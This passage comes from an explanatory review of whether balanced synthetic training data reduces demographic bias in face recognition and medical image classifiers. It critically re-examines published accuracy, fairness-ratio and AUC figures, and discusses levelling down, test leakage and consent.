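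The variety of the rendered images mattered more than their number. In a longer version of the study, *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition* (2018), the team rendered the same number of images but turned no head more than 35° to the side. Pretraining on these images before fine-tuning on all the real photographs lowered the share of matching pairs the recogniser accepted on IJB-A to 82.7%, from 86.8% without pretraining.

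Kortylewski and colleagues also found that varied images of some people do little to help a network recognise others. They trained two older types of neural network to recognise 30 imaginary people, showing half of them only from the left and the other half only from the right. The networks had seen every angle, but they were hardly better at recognising a person from the unfamiliar side than networks that had never seen anyone from that side. If this holds for demographic groups, a generator that produces varied poses for White faces and mostly frontal ones for everyone else would not help the other groups much.

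The experiments covered bias in head pose and in the number of people, and the tables in the longer version give no results for demographic groups. The pretrained recognisers also trained for longer than the others, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

### Balanced labels and varied faces

Learned generators are at a disadvantage to renderers because they reproduce the imbalance of the photographs they were trained on. In *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, Huber, Luu and colleagues (2024) used automatic classifiers to estimate the demographics of three synthetic training sets and the two real collections they were made from. CASIA-WebFace was 80% White, and so was the synthetic set made from it. FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr, was 67% White, and the two sets made from it were 70% and 71% White.

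The imbalance sometimes grew. People aged 60 or over made up 4% of FFHQ but only 0.6% and 0.2% of the sets derived from it. Men made up 55% of CASIA-WebFace and at least 60% of its synthetic counterpart, though the exact share is unclear because the paper's figures for men and women in that set add up to 106%. Some of these differences may come from the classifiers, since the age classifier identified the right age band only about 60% of the time.

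A face recogniser learns from several images of each person, but in the synthetic set Syn_10K_50, images meant to show the same person also differed in gender. The most common gender accounted for only 71% of a person's images on average, compared with 95% in CASIA-WebFace. Huber and colleagues think this is because the method blends two identities without checking that they have the same gender or ethnicity.

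The obvious remedy is to change how examples are drawn from the generator. *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data* (Chang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that aims to cover the range of possible examples uniformly while keeping their quality high. The method addresses the proportions a generator has learned, but it can't supply faces the generator can't make.

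In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) measured demographic balance and variety separately. They asked the image generator Flux.2 for 1,000 faces, first without specifying who should appear and then cycling through descriptions of different ages, races and genders. The descriptions made the groups much more balanced but the faces more alike. The average distance between each face and the one most similar to it, measured by a face recogniser, fell from 0.26 to 0.20.

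The team's own method generates the identity before the image. A face recogniser turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for different pictures of the same person. The researchers trained a small model on about 50,000 embeddings of real faces to produce new ones for a requested age, race and gender. A second generator, Arc2Face, turned the new embeddings into images. In the same test, the average distance between a face and its nearest neighbour was 0.75.

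Even this method produced more near-duplicates in groups that were rare among the 50,000 real faces. The researchers removed these duplicates, along with images that had visible flaws or didn't match their labels. Only about 15,000 of the 28,000 identities remained, and the balance between age groups was worse.

### A smaller gap with worse results for everyone

*Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data* (Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, provides the clearest comparison of balanced synthetic data with real data. The researchers prompted two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, to generate 200 faces for every combination of seven age groups, two genders and four races (White, Black, East Asian and Latino), which gave 11,200 imaginary people per model. They then used other generators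 to produce more images of each person with different poses and lighting.

They trained the same type of recogniser on each synthetic set and on real photographs of about the same number of people. They tested each recogniser on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has 6,000 pairs of real photographs for each of four groups. Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the standard deviation of the four groups' accuracies, which the researchers use to measure bias.

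| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace42M sample (real) | 81.8 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 3.0 |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 87.4 | 85.1 | 92.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion, balanced | 74.6 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 1.1 |
| Flux, balanced | 68.3 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 2.3 |

Korshunov and colleagues conclude that balancing synthetic data can significantly reduce racial bias. The standard deviation with the Stable Diffusion set is about a third of that with the WebFace42M sample, but accuracy was also lower, by 12.9 points for Caucasian faces and 7.2 points for African ones. The gap between these two groups shrank from 8.3 points to 2.6 because the better-served group lost more. The error rate on African faces, which a fairer system should have reduced, rose from 18.2% to 25.4%, an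 increase of 40%.

Some of this narrowing would happen in any recogniser that got worse. Replacing 28% of the WebFace recogniser's answers with coin flips would lower its average accuracy to about 75.5%, the same as with the Stable Diffusion set, and shrink the gap between Caucasian and African faces from 8.3 points to 6.0. Random errors would account for about two fifths of the narrowing. The rest is a real difference in how the errors are distributed. At the same average accuracy, the recogniser with coin flips would classify about 72.9% of African pairs correctly, compared with about 74.6% for the one trained on synthetic faces.

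The balanced prompts may not explain this difference. None of them asked for Indian faces, yet the Stable Diffusion recogniser did slightly better on Indian faces than on African or Asian ones. The standard deviation was twice as large with Flux, which received the same prompts. Korshunov and colleagues suggest that Flux produces polished portraits while Stable Diffusion's images look more like everyday photographs. To isolate the effect of balance, they would have needed an unbalanced set from the same generator or a balanced set of real photographs.

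The synthetic sets also had an advantage. Each set, real or synthetic, had about 10,000 people, but the programs that produced different images of each imaginary person had been trained on huge collections of real pictures. One of them, Arc2Face, had been trained on the full WebFace42M, of which the real training set was a sample. Models trained on the synthetic sets were still less accurate for every group than those trained on the real set.

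The recogniser trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photographs, was more accurate for every group than the one trained on the WebFace42M sample, and its results varied less between groups. But on IJB-B, a harder test, it accepted only 14% of matching pairs at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, compared with 87% for the WebFace42M sample and 55% for the Stable Diffusion set.

Other teams have also found that balanced synthetic data shows more benefit when compared with other synthetic data than with real photographs. *Fairer Analysis and Demographically Balanced Face Generation for Fairer Face Verification* (2024) reports that recognisers trained on its balanced set were fairer and more accurate than those trained on other synthetic sets, but less accurate than those trained on real photographs.

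### Combining accuracy and fairness in one score

The organisers of FRCSyn, a series of competitions in 2024 for face recognisers trained with synthetic data, used a trade-off score that subtracts the standard deviation of the groups' accuracies from their average. On this score, the WebFace42M sample gets 85.3 − 3.0 = 82.3 and the balanced Stable Diffusion set gets 75.5 − 1.1 = 74.4. The score penalises levelling down here because the loss in average accuracy was about five times the reduction in the standard deviation.

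The trade-off score's weakness is that it depends on how hard the test is. Among the synthetic sets in the Idiap study, one with 24 images of each imaginary person had the best score on RFW, with an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 77.3% for a similar set with 16 images of each. On IJB-B, however, at a stricter threshold (an FMR of 1 in 10,000), the recogniser trained on 24 images per person accepted only 20% of matching pairs, compared with 65% for 16 images and 7% for 32. A developer who relied on the RFW score would therefore have chosen a recogniser that missed 80% of matching pairs at the stricter threshold.

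Korshunov and colleagues, citing a later FRCSyn report among others, write that recognisers trained only on synthetic faces still make more errors than those trained on a similar amount of real data, and that their error rates vary more between groups. The gap in overall accuracy may be closing, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that recognisers trained on synthetic faces now rival those trained on real photographs. If so, developers may no longer have to accept large losses in accuracy for every group, but they would still need to check whether accuracy has improved equally for all groups.

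### How an error ratio can make a weak recogniser look fair

Ratios of error rates are useful for comparing accurate systems, but they can hide levelling down. Suppose recogniser X misses 5% of matching pairs overall and 10% in group B, a ratio of 2. Recogniser Y misses 80% overall and 90% in group B, a ratio of 1.13. Y looks fairer by this ratio, although it misses group B's matching pairs nine times as often as X does and its gap in percentage points is twice as large.

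Huber and colleagues measured bias by dividing the error rate of the worst-served group on RFW by that of the best-served group. The ratio was 2.10 for a recogniser trained on real photographs and 1.34 for SynFace, which was trained on synthetic faces. But SynFace was right about only 60% of African pairs and 70% of Caucasian ones, compared with 86% and 93% for the other recogniser. Huber and colleagues suggest that inconsistent ethnicity among the images of one synthetic person may reduce bias. A simpler explanation for the lower ratio is that SynFace was poor for everyone. Its error rate was 30% even for its best-served group, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.67 unless SynFace did worse than guessing on another group.

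The main fairness result in *SynthFaces* has a similar problem. Karpukhin and colleagues trained a recogniser on 500,000 generated images of 10,000 people, balanced by age, race and gender. They set a threshold that gave an overall FMR of 0.1% and divided the share of matching pairs that the recogniser missed in each group g (its FNMR) by the overall share:

ratio(g) = FNMR(g) / FNMR(all)

A ratio of 1 means that a group's rate equals the overall rate, and the researchers report the highest ratio among the racial groups. This ratio averaged 1.10 over five standard tests for SynthFaces, compared with 1.28 for HyperFace and 1.53 for Vec2Face, both synthetic sets. The researchers describe the reduction from Vec2Face to SynthFaces as 40%, but by their figures it is 28%.

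No group can have an FNMR above 1, so

ratio(g) ≤ 1 / FNMR(all)

If a recogniser misses half of all matching pairs, no group's ratio can exceed 2, and if it misses 90%, the limit is 1.11. The paper and its appendix don't give an absolute FNMR, but they give overall accuracy, which is enough to calculate a minimum FNMR.

Standard tests of this kind have equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so accuracy is 1 − (FMR + FNMR)/2. If the reported accuracy A is the best that any threshold achieves, then at every threshold

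FNMR ≥ 2(1 − A) − FMR

On CPLFW, a test with large differences in pose, the SynthFaces recogniser was 67.9% accurate. At an FMR of 0.1%, it must therefore have missed at least 2 × 0.321 − 0.001 = 64.1% of matching pairs, and no group's ratio could exceed 1.56. The table shows the same calculation for all five tests.

| Test | Accuracy, Vec2Face | Accuracy, SynthFaces | Reported ratio, Vec2Face | Reported ratio, SynthFaces | Limit on ratio, SynthFaces |
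|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.3% | 91.3% | 2.22 | 1.20 | 5.8 |
| CFP-FP | 91.3% | 72.7% | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| AgeDB-30 | 94.5% | 71.3% | 1.56 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| CALFW | 94.6% | 79.1% | 1.19 | 1.17 | 2.4 |
| CPLFW | 87.7% | 67.9% | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

For Vec2Face, the limit is above 4 on every test. The true limits for SynthFaces are probably lower than those in the table, because a threshold that allows only 0.1% false matches is much stricter than the one that gives the best accuracy. SynthFaces had its lowest ratio on CPLFW, where its accuracy was also lowest. Balanced training may still have had an effect, but the ratios can't separate it from the effect of poor recognition. The absolute FNMR of each group would show whether balanced training had an effect.

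Besides the balance of their training data, the recognisers also differed in size and number of training images. SynthFaces had a larger network than Vec2Face and 500,000 training images instead of 300,000. The paper gives two explanations for SynthFaces' lower accuracy. The main text says that a model trained on balanced data may score lower on established tests, while the appendix says that the recogniser was at an earlier stage of training. If the appendix is right, SynthFaces' ratios could rise as further training lowers its overall FNMR.

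Many of the groups in these tests are also small. AgeDB-30, for example, is 88% White, so chance can strongly affect the ratios for the other groups. The researchers therefore ran a further test on Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), where the ratios were 1.01 for SynthFaces, 1.06 for Vec2Face and 1.10 for HyperFace. Differences this small are again hard to interpret without the absolute rates. None of the ratios covers false matches, where NIST found the largest demographic differences.

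*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) shows how easily a test can reach this limit. It trains recognisers on synthetic low-resolution images to improve their results on small faces. When faces were 14 or 7 pixels across, every recogniser missed more than 90% of matching pairs, so no group's FNMR could have exceeded 1.11 times the overall FNMR. At other sizes, the extra training improved average accuracy but did not consistently make false match rates more equal. Caucasian faces still had the best results and African faces the worst.

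In a different task, SynthFaces improved both accuracy and fairness. Karpukhin and colleagues fine-tuned a model that answers questions about pictures so that it could identify a person's gender, race and age. Average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 79.7%, and the average gap between groups fell from 17.6 points to 13.8. The test images came from the same synthetic source as the training images, so the result may not hold for photographs of real people.

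### Correcting a classifier without losing what it has learned

Because real photographs give better accuracy and synthetic ones are easier to balance, many researchers now combine them, but simply mixing the two may not be enough to remove bias. In *AIM-Fair*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect smiling in celebrity photographs and compared their accuracy for men and women. A classifier trained on real photographs was accurate but biased, while one trained on balanced synthetic images was fairer but less accurate. Adding synthetic images to the real ones raised accuracy slightly and did little for fairness.

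The team therefore started with the biased classifier and fine-tuned it on balanced images from Stable Diffusion. To make these more varied, the language model GPT-4 wrote detailed prompts that specified facial features, hair and the angle of the head. Ordinary fine-tuning would change every part of the network, so the classifier would adapt to the look of synthetic images as well as to the better balance. Zhao and colleagues tried to change only the parts that matter for balance, using three sets of images:

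1. Real photographs, with their usual bias (R).
2. Synthetic images with the same bias (S1).
3. Balanced synthetic images (S2).

For each set, they calculated the gradient g, which shows how training on that set would change each part of the network. They then compared the gradients:

Δ1 = |g(R) − g(S1)|

Δ2 = |g(S1) − g(S2)|

R and S1 have the same bias, so a large Δ1 means a part responds to the difference between real and synthetic images. S1 and S2 are both synthetic, so a large Δ2 means the part responds to the bias. Fine-tuning updates only the parts that are both among those with the smallest Δ1 and among those with the largest Δ2.

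Suppose one part of the classifier has gradients of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.10 on the three sets. Its Δ1 is 0.02 and its Δ2 is 0.38, so it is a good candidate for updating. Another part has gradients of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.08, which give a Δ1 of 0.40 and a Δ2 of 0.02. Fine-tuning does not update this part, because changing it would mostly adapt the classifier to synthetic images.

Zhao and colleagues report that this kept the accuracy of the original classifier and substantially improved fairness, including accuracy for the worst-served group. It also beat fine-tuning the whole network on both accuracy and fairness. If the worst-served group really does better, the fairness gain is not just levelling down. Nobody has to label the gender or race of the people in the real photographs, but the developer must still know roughly how the real data is biased. Otherwise, S1 won't have the same bias and the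 comparison won't isolate the realism gap.

Korshunov and colleagues describe a method that uses the opposite order, called From Fake to Real, which pretrains a classifier on balanced synthetic images and then fine-tunes it on real ones. Because the two kinds of image are never in the same training set, the classifier can't use traces of the generator to predict the label. The method was designed for general image recognition, so it doesn't address face recognition's need for several consistent images of each person. According to Science News, researchers plan to try this order for face recognition, with real photographs of people who have consented.

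### Consent and the appearance of diversity

Privacy is a major reason to train on synthetic faces even when real ones give better results. Science News reports that Clearview AI, which supplies face recognition to the police, has gathered an estimated 60 billion images from sites such as Instagram and Facebook without consent. Pavel Korshunov told the magazine that with synthetic faces "there's no problem with privacy", assuming the generator does not reproduce a real face.

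That assumption is hard to check. Karpukhin and colleagues measured the distance from each generated identity to the nearest real one in the generator's training data. The average distance was 0.74, compared with 0.43 for identities made by blending real ones. But an average can't rule out a few close copies, and the researchers say they offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

Training a generator can also involve using people's photographs without their consent, even if the generator never reproduces anyone. The generators in the study described by Science News had learned from some of the largest image collections in existence, although the article says that generators need only thousands of real images, far fewer than the millions needed to train a recogniser directly. SynthFaces also drew on existing collections of faces and on other pictures of people from the internet. Synthetic data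 can reduce the number of people who handle these photographs, but the people in them have still not agreed to their use.

In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) warn that synthetic data can be a way around consent. They also warn of "diversity-washing", in which synthetic examples make a data set look more representative than it is and give its users false confidence.

The Idiap results show how this could happen. A company could truthfully advertise that Black people make up a quarter of its synthetic training set and that its recogniser's accuracy varies only a third as much between groups as with real photographs, even though the recogniser would make 40% more errors on African faces.

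The privacy argument for synthetic data is stronger when developers are open about these limits. Collections of real faces have often been unrepresentative and gathered without consent, so refusing synthetic data isn't enough to solve either problem. A developer could train mostly on synthetic faces and pay a smaller number of people for photographs to fine-tune and test the recogniser. They would know what their pictures were for, and the test results would show whether the diversity of the synthetic faces had improved recognition of real ones.

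## Retraining experiments with medical images

Balanced synthetic training data tended to narrow the gaps between groups in face recognition by making recognition worse for everyone. Results have been better with medical images. In several studies, classifiers became more accurate and most gaps shrank, especially at hospitals that had supplied no training images.

Tests at outside hospitals matter because a correction for bias may work only at the hospital that supplied the training images. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that stopping a classifier from using signs of age, sex or race can narrow gaps between groups there, but that the improvement does not carry over to other hospitals.

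### One method for three kinds of image

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested a single method on tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The team, mostly from Google, worked in three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on images with a known diagnosis and, where available, on unlabelled ones. With each image, the model receives a list of numbers that gives the diagnosis and sometimes also the hospital or the patient's sex, age or skin tone. For unlabelled images, the entries for the diagnosis are zero.
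2. Generate new images. Each diagnosis keeps its original share, but if the model knows the hospital or group, every hospital or group becomes equally common.
3. Train a classifier on real and synthetic images together. A program picks a real image with probability α and a synthetic one otherwise. The researchers chose α by testing several values on separate real images.

| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays | Skin |
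|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes | Detect five conditions | Choose among 27 conditions |
| Unlabelled images for the generator | 1.8 million, from the training hospitals | None | Images from the US, Australia and Colombia |
| What the generator was told | Diagnosis, with or without hospital | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, with or without sex, age or skin tone |
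| Synthetic share of the classifier's training images | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Outside test | A hospital that stains tissue differently | 17,723 X-rays from another institution | Patients in Australia and Colombia |

On tissue slides from the outside hospital, synthetic images combined with random colour changes raised accuracy by 48.5% relative to training without augmentation. But the gain over random colour changes alone was only 3.2%, so the colour changes by themselves must have raised accuracy by about 44%. The classifier trained without augmentation was also very weak. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, and this classifier can't have been above 67%, because a 48.5% increase would then have taken it past 100%.

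The synthetic slides also narrowed the accuracy gap between the three training hospitals, by 20 percentage points according to the text and by 30% according to the summary table. This gap is between laboratories rather than groups of people.

The best classifier for chest X-rays was trained only on synthetic images. At the outside institution, it raised the average AUC by 5.2% and narrowed the gap between men and women by 44.6%. The paper also gives this reduction as 0.031, which implies that the gap fell from about 0.07 to 0.04.

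A better balance between the sexes can't explain this, because the generator received only the diagnosis and probably reproduced the mix in its training images, 59% of which came from men. It also learned from the same X-rays as the classifier, apart from some with uncertain diagnoses. Ktena and colleagues describe the generator as a form of regularisation, which fits this result. They also suggest that synthetic images are more typical examples of a disease than real ones. Of more than 15,000 real skin images, only five showed a melanoma that the experts had labelled with high confidence, while the generator could produce many clear examples.

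The gap between racial groups, defined as the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, shrank by 31.7%, but the researchers could measure this only on patients from the training hospital. Some race labels covered very few people. For example, there were only 30 American Indians or Alaska natives. If each label counted as a group, chance could have had a large effect on the result.

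### Very few examples of one sex

In the skin experiment, the researchers reduced the under-represented sex to at most 100 labelled training images. They measured sensitivity, the share of cancers the classifier detects, for three skin cancers. Adding synthetic images to the real ones raised sensitivity by 27.3% among patients like those in the training set and by 63.5% among the Australian patients. For the Australians, the gap between men and women became 7.5 times smaller. If the absolute reduction of 0.044 in the summary table refers to the same comparison, the gap fell from about 5 percentage points to less than 1.

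Two details make the Australian result look stronger than it is. The under-represented sex in the training set was over-represented among the Australian patients, so any improvement for that sex had a large effect on the overall figure. The generator was also trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, while the classifiers trained on real images were not. A fairer comparison would have used the unlabelled photographs for those classifiers too, for example in pretraining. The chest X-ray experiment avoids the second problem because its generator was not trained on any data from the outside institution.

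Ktena and colleagues trained all classifiers for the same number of steps and compared five runs of each method. Showing the classifier images of the rarer sex more often narrowed the gap slightly and improved performance. Combining standard image changes, such as rotation and cropping, improved performance but widened the gap. For the Australian patients, only the synthetic images both narrowed the gap and improved performance by a large amount.

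### Mixing synthetic images in or training on them first

Ktena and colleagues mixed real and synthetic images throughout training. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) compared this with pretraining on synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones. They made their generator, RoentGen-v2, by further training Stable Diffusion on about 67,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Its prompts combine a patient's age, race and sex with the radiologist's summary.

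The team took each summary from the training set and requested versions for both sexes and for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients, which produced 565,154 synthetic X-rays. They trained one classifier on only the real X-rays, one on a mix of real and synthetic X-rays, and one on the synthetic X-rays followed by the real ones. The table gives the average AUC over eight labels.

| Test set | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
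|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (training hospital) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert, California | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH, Maryland | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr, Vietnam | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Pretraining did at least as well as mixing in every case, using the same images. One reason may be that real X-rays made up only about a tenth of the mixture. Pretraining ends with a stage that uses only real X-rays, which can correct what the classifier learned from the generator's errors.

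The effect on fairness was less consistent. The next table shows the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in AUC and in the missed-disease rate, which is the share of patients with disease whom the classifier labels "no finding".

| Test set and groups | AUC gap: real only | AUC gap: pretrained | Missed-disease gap: real only | Missed-disease gap: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
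| Boston, sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.210 |
| CheXpert, sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| Boston, sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.614 | 0.519 |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.434 | 0.346 |
| NIH, sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.269 |
| PadChest, sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.490 |

The AUC gap between groups defined by sex and race in Boston did not change. The gap between groups defined by sex and age in Spain widened by 7%, because AUC rose in all eight groups but rose more in the best-served group than in the worst-served one. For every AUC gap in the table, the 95% confidence intervals before and after pretraining overlap, so chance could account for the widening and for some of the narrowing.

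The missed-disease gap shrank everywhere, but a classifier can reduce it by labeling fewer X-rays as normal, which causes more false alarms. For groups defined by sex and age, the classifiers trained only on synthetic X-rays had the smallest missed-disease gaps, although pretraining followed by training on real X-rays gave a higher AUC.

Asian women in Boston were the only group in any of these tests whose AUC did not improve significantly. The generator was trained on 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients, the fewest of any group, compared with 45,102 of White patients. An automatic race classifier was also less likely to recognise the generated X-rays of Asian patients as such, so the final synthetic set contained about 98,000 X-rays for this group and about 156,000 for each of the other three.

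### A small number of real slices after pretraining

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose audit of chest CT scans with synthetic slices was discussed above, also tested pretraining and found a much larger advantage for it. They trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 and measured the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for ten groups defined by sex and age. The balanced synthetic set had 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, age range and diagnosis.

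| Training data | Average MCC | Worst group's MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| All real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The paper gives the average in the last row as 0.83 in one place and as 0.805 in its comparison of pretraining with mixing over five training runs. Both figures are higher than the result for all the real slices.

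The third and fifth rows use almost the same data, but the worst group's MCC is more than three times as high with pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to the ratio of synthetic to real slices, which is 80 to 1 in the mixture. The classifier trains on batches of 64 slices, so each batch contains less than one real slice on average, too few to correct the generator's errors. In the two-stage version, the classifier first learns general features from the synthetic slices and then adjusts them on real slices only, at a tenth of the learning rate.

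This comparison changes both the order of training and the influence of the real slices. Even with only 500 real slices, Ktena and colleagues' method could have filled half of every batch with them by repeating each one many times. None of the 22 training set-ups in the CT study did this, so an ordinary mixture with more weight on the real slices might have closed part of the gap.

Ibrahim and colleagues also write that adding the synthetic slices to 500 real ones harmed the classifier. Its average MCC was 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the classifier trained on all 58,499 real slices, so the mixture is a poor substitute for the full real set. But they did not train a classifier on the 500 real slices alone, so it is unknown whether adding the synthetic ones made it worse.

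### The real slices behind the synthetic ones

Ibrahim and colleagues describe fine-tuning on 585 slices, 1% of the real training set, as a hundredfold gain in data efficiency. That figure excludes the 62,829 real slices used to train the generator. In total, the method used 63,414 real slices, about 5,000 more than the classifier it beat was trained on. Moroianu and colleagues' results need the same correction. Their pretrained classifier matched the baseline with fewer than 10,000 real X-rays in the second stage, but the generator had already been trained on the full set.

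The claim would still be useful to a small hospital that could download a finished generator and had only a few hundred labelled scans of its own. Checking it would require fine-tuning and testing at such a hospital, but the CT experiment used a single collection throughout.

A more serious problem is that the generator had probably seen the test patients, as in the audit. According to the paper, these experiments used a standard split into training, validation and hold-out slices, and the hold-out slices were used to train the generator. If it had seen them, only the classifiers trained on synthetic slices had indirect information about the test patients.

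The leak can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining on synthetic slices with the natural mix of patients gave worse results than using real slices alone, however many real slices the second stage used. But the balanced set could have made the leak more useful. A rare group contains few patients, so a generator used to make thousands of slices for that group may produce many close variations on those few patients' slices. That would explain why the worst group's score rose the most.

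It is also unclear whether demographic balance caused the improvement. The balanced and natural sets differed in their share of diseased slices as well as their mix of ages and sexes. Since the generator may not depict age reliably, balancing sick and healthy slices may have mattered more than balancing ages.

The worst group's score can also depend on very few slices. Suppose a group has 500 slices, 5 of them diseased. A classifier that finds 1 of the 5 and raises 5 false alarms has an MCC of 0.17, while one that finds 3 and raises 3 false alarms has an MCC of 0.54. This gap comes from only four slices, and repeating the training five times on the same data doesn't show how much the score would change with different patients.

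### Who gains when a gap narrows

Other recent results differ in whether the gap shrank because the worst-served group did better. *FairGen* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, its synthetic images raised men's AUC from 0.71 to 0.74, much closer to women's, without lowering women's AUC. *CIPHER* (2026) reports that the gap between age groups shrank by 36% and the gap between racial groups by 44%, while the average AUC rose by only 0.001. With so little change in the average, better-served groups may have lost about as much as others gained.

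Balancing one attribute may also do little to reduce bias in another. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) uses synthetic chest X-rays to break a correlation between sex and disease. All three methods it compares slightly narrowed the gap between the sexes. The researchers had not tried to balance age, and the effect on the gap between age groups depended on the method, with one helping less than the other two.

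### Skin disease on light and dark skin

Skin disease is a hard test for generators because the same condition can look different on light and dark skin, and most collections contain few images of dark skin. In *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models*, Sagers, Groh and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on images from one end of the Fitzpatrick skin-type scale and tested them on images from the other. For each disease, they took 8 real images of the missing skin types and used OpenAI's DALL·E 2 to make 32 variations. The table shows the percentage of images of each disease that the classifier identified correctly.

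| Disease and test images | Without the missing skin types | With 8 real images | With 8 real and 32 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophilic dermatoses, dark skin | 24.3 | 59.4 | 67.5 |
| Psoriasis, dark skin | 75.3 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma, dark skin | 54.5 | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| Neutrophilic dermatoses, light skin | 17.5 | 31.0 | 61.0 |
| Psoriasis, light skin | 24.9 | 35.9 | 50.4 |
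| Squamous cell carcinoma, light skin | 27.2 | 34.9 | 57.7 |

On dark skin, the 8 real images improved the classifiers at least as much as the 32 synthetic ones. The synthetic images added between 0 and 8 percentage points there, but between 14 and 30 points on light skin. This may be because DALL·E 2 is better at depicting disease on light skin. The classifiers trained on dark skin also started with only about a quarter as many real images, which left more room for improvement. The results on dark skin are imprecise because there were as few as 37 test images for one disease.

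These figures count only images of the disease that the researchers added, so a classifier can improve its score by giving that diagnosis more often. This seems to have happened with squamous cell carcinoma. After the researchers added light-skinned examples of this cancer to a training set of dark-skinned images, accuracy on light-skinned images of another skin cancer, basal cell carcinoma, fell from 66.4% to 30.7%. The classifier gained about 83 correct answers on squamous cell carcinoma and lost about 86 on basal cell carcinoma. It had probably learned that light skin was a sign of squamous cell carcinoma, because every light-skinned training image showed that disease.

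In a larger study, much of the same team generated 458,920 images with Stable Diffusion (Sagers, Diao and colleagues, 2023, *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*). With 32 real images for each of nine diseases, adding ten synthetic images per real one raised accuracy by up to 13 points, about as much as doubling the number of real images. With 228 real images per disease, accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +2.0 points, and none of the changes was significant. Adding more than ten synthetic images per real one did not significantly improve accuracy further.

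Sagers and colleagues also tested a classifier that separates malignant from benign conditions. For the darkest skin types, the best method raised accuracy from 76.9% to 84.4%. But the test set had only 32 images for each range of skin types, so the gain is between two and three more correctly classified images. The classifier was already most accurate for the darkest skin types before the researchers added synthetic images, so the experiment had no disadvantage to correct for this group.

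Later skin studies have similar weaknesses. *DermDiff* (2025) found that synthetic images did not improve accuracy on a collection of biopsy-confirmed images, although AUC rose across skin tones. A model had predicted the skin tones in the test images, so errors in those predictions could affect the comparison.

In *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026), Shabu, Ansari and Aslam added 808 synthetic images of dark skin to a collection of 17,728 real images. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 92.1%, but the second figure comes from a test set that included synthetic images, and AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.948. The researchers conclude that the method can substantially reduce bias but give no results by skin tone. Some of the "dark skin" images may not show dark skin, because the researchers estimated skin type from pixel colour. This gave 1,352 images of the darkest type but only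 55 of the next darkest, a pattern that poor lighting or large dark lesions could produce.

### Checking generated disease in each group

Synthetic images can teach a classifier the wrong signs of disease if the generator has never learned what the disease looks like in a particular group. Ktena and colleagues asked three dermatologists to examine 488 synthetic images each. The dermatologists considered half the images good enough for a diagnosis, and their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time. On real images, other dermatologists agreed with their colleagues' diagnosis 54% of the time. These figures combine all skin tones, so the generator could have done well on light skin and badly on dark skin.

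Moroianu and colleagues used automatic classifiers to discard any X-ray whose apparent age, sex or race didn't match the prompt. The classifiers identified sex and race slightly more accurately on synthetic X-rays than on real ones, but a disease classifier did worse on the synthetic ones, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.88. The generator therefore depicted signs of group membership more clearly than signs of disease, and the filter did not correct the weaker signs of disease. Generators can also fail to depict the requested group. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025), the generated skin did not become steadily darker when the prompt asked for darker types.

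*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check. In the Boston X-rays, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have only 47 to 92 training images. CompDiff learns separate representations of age, sex and race and combines them, so it can use what it has learned about elderly patients, Asian patients and women to generate an X-ray of an elderly Asian woman.

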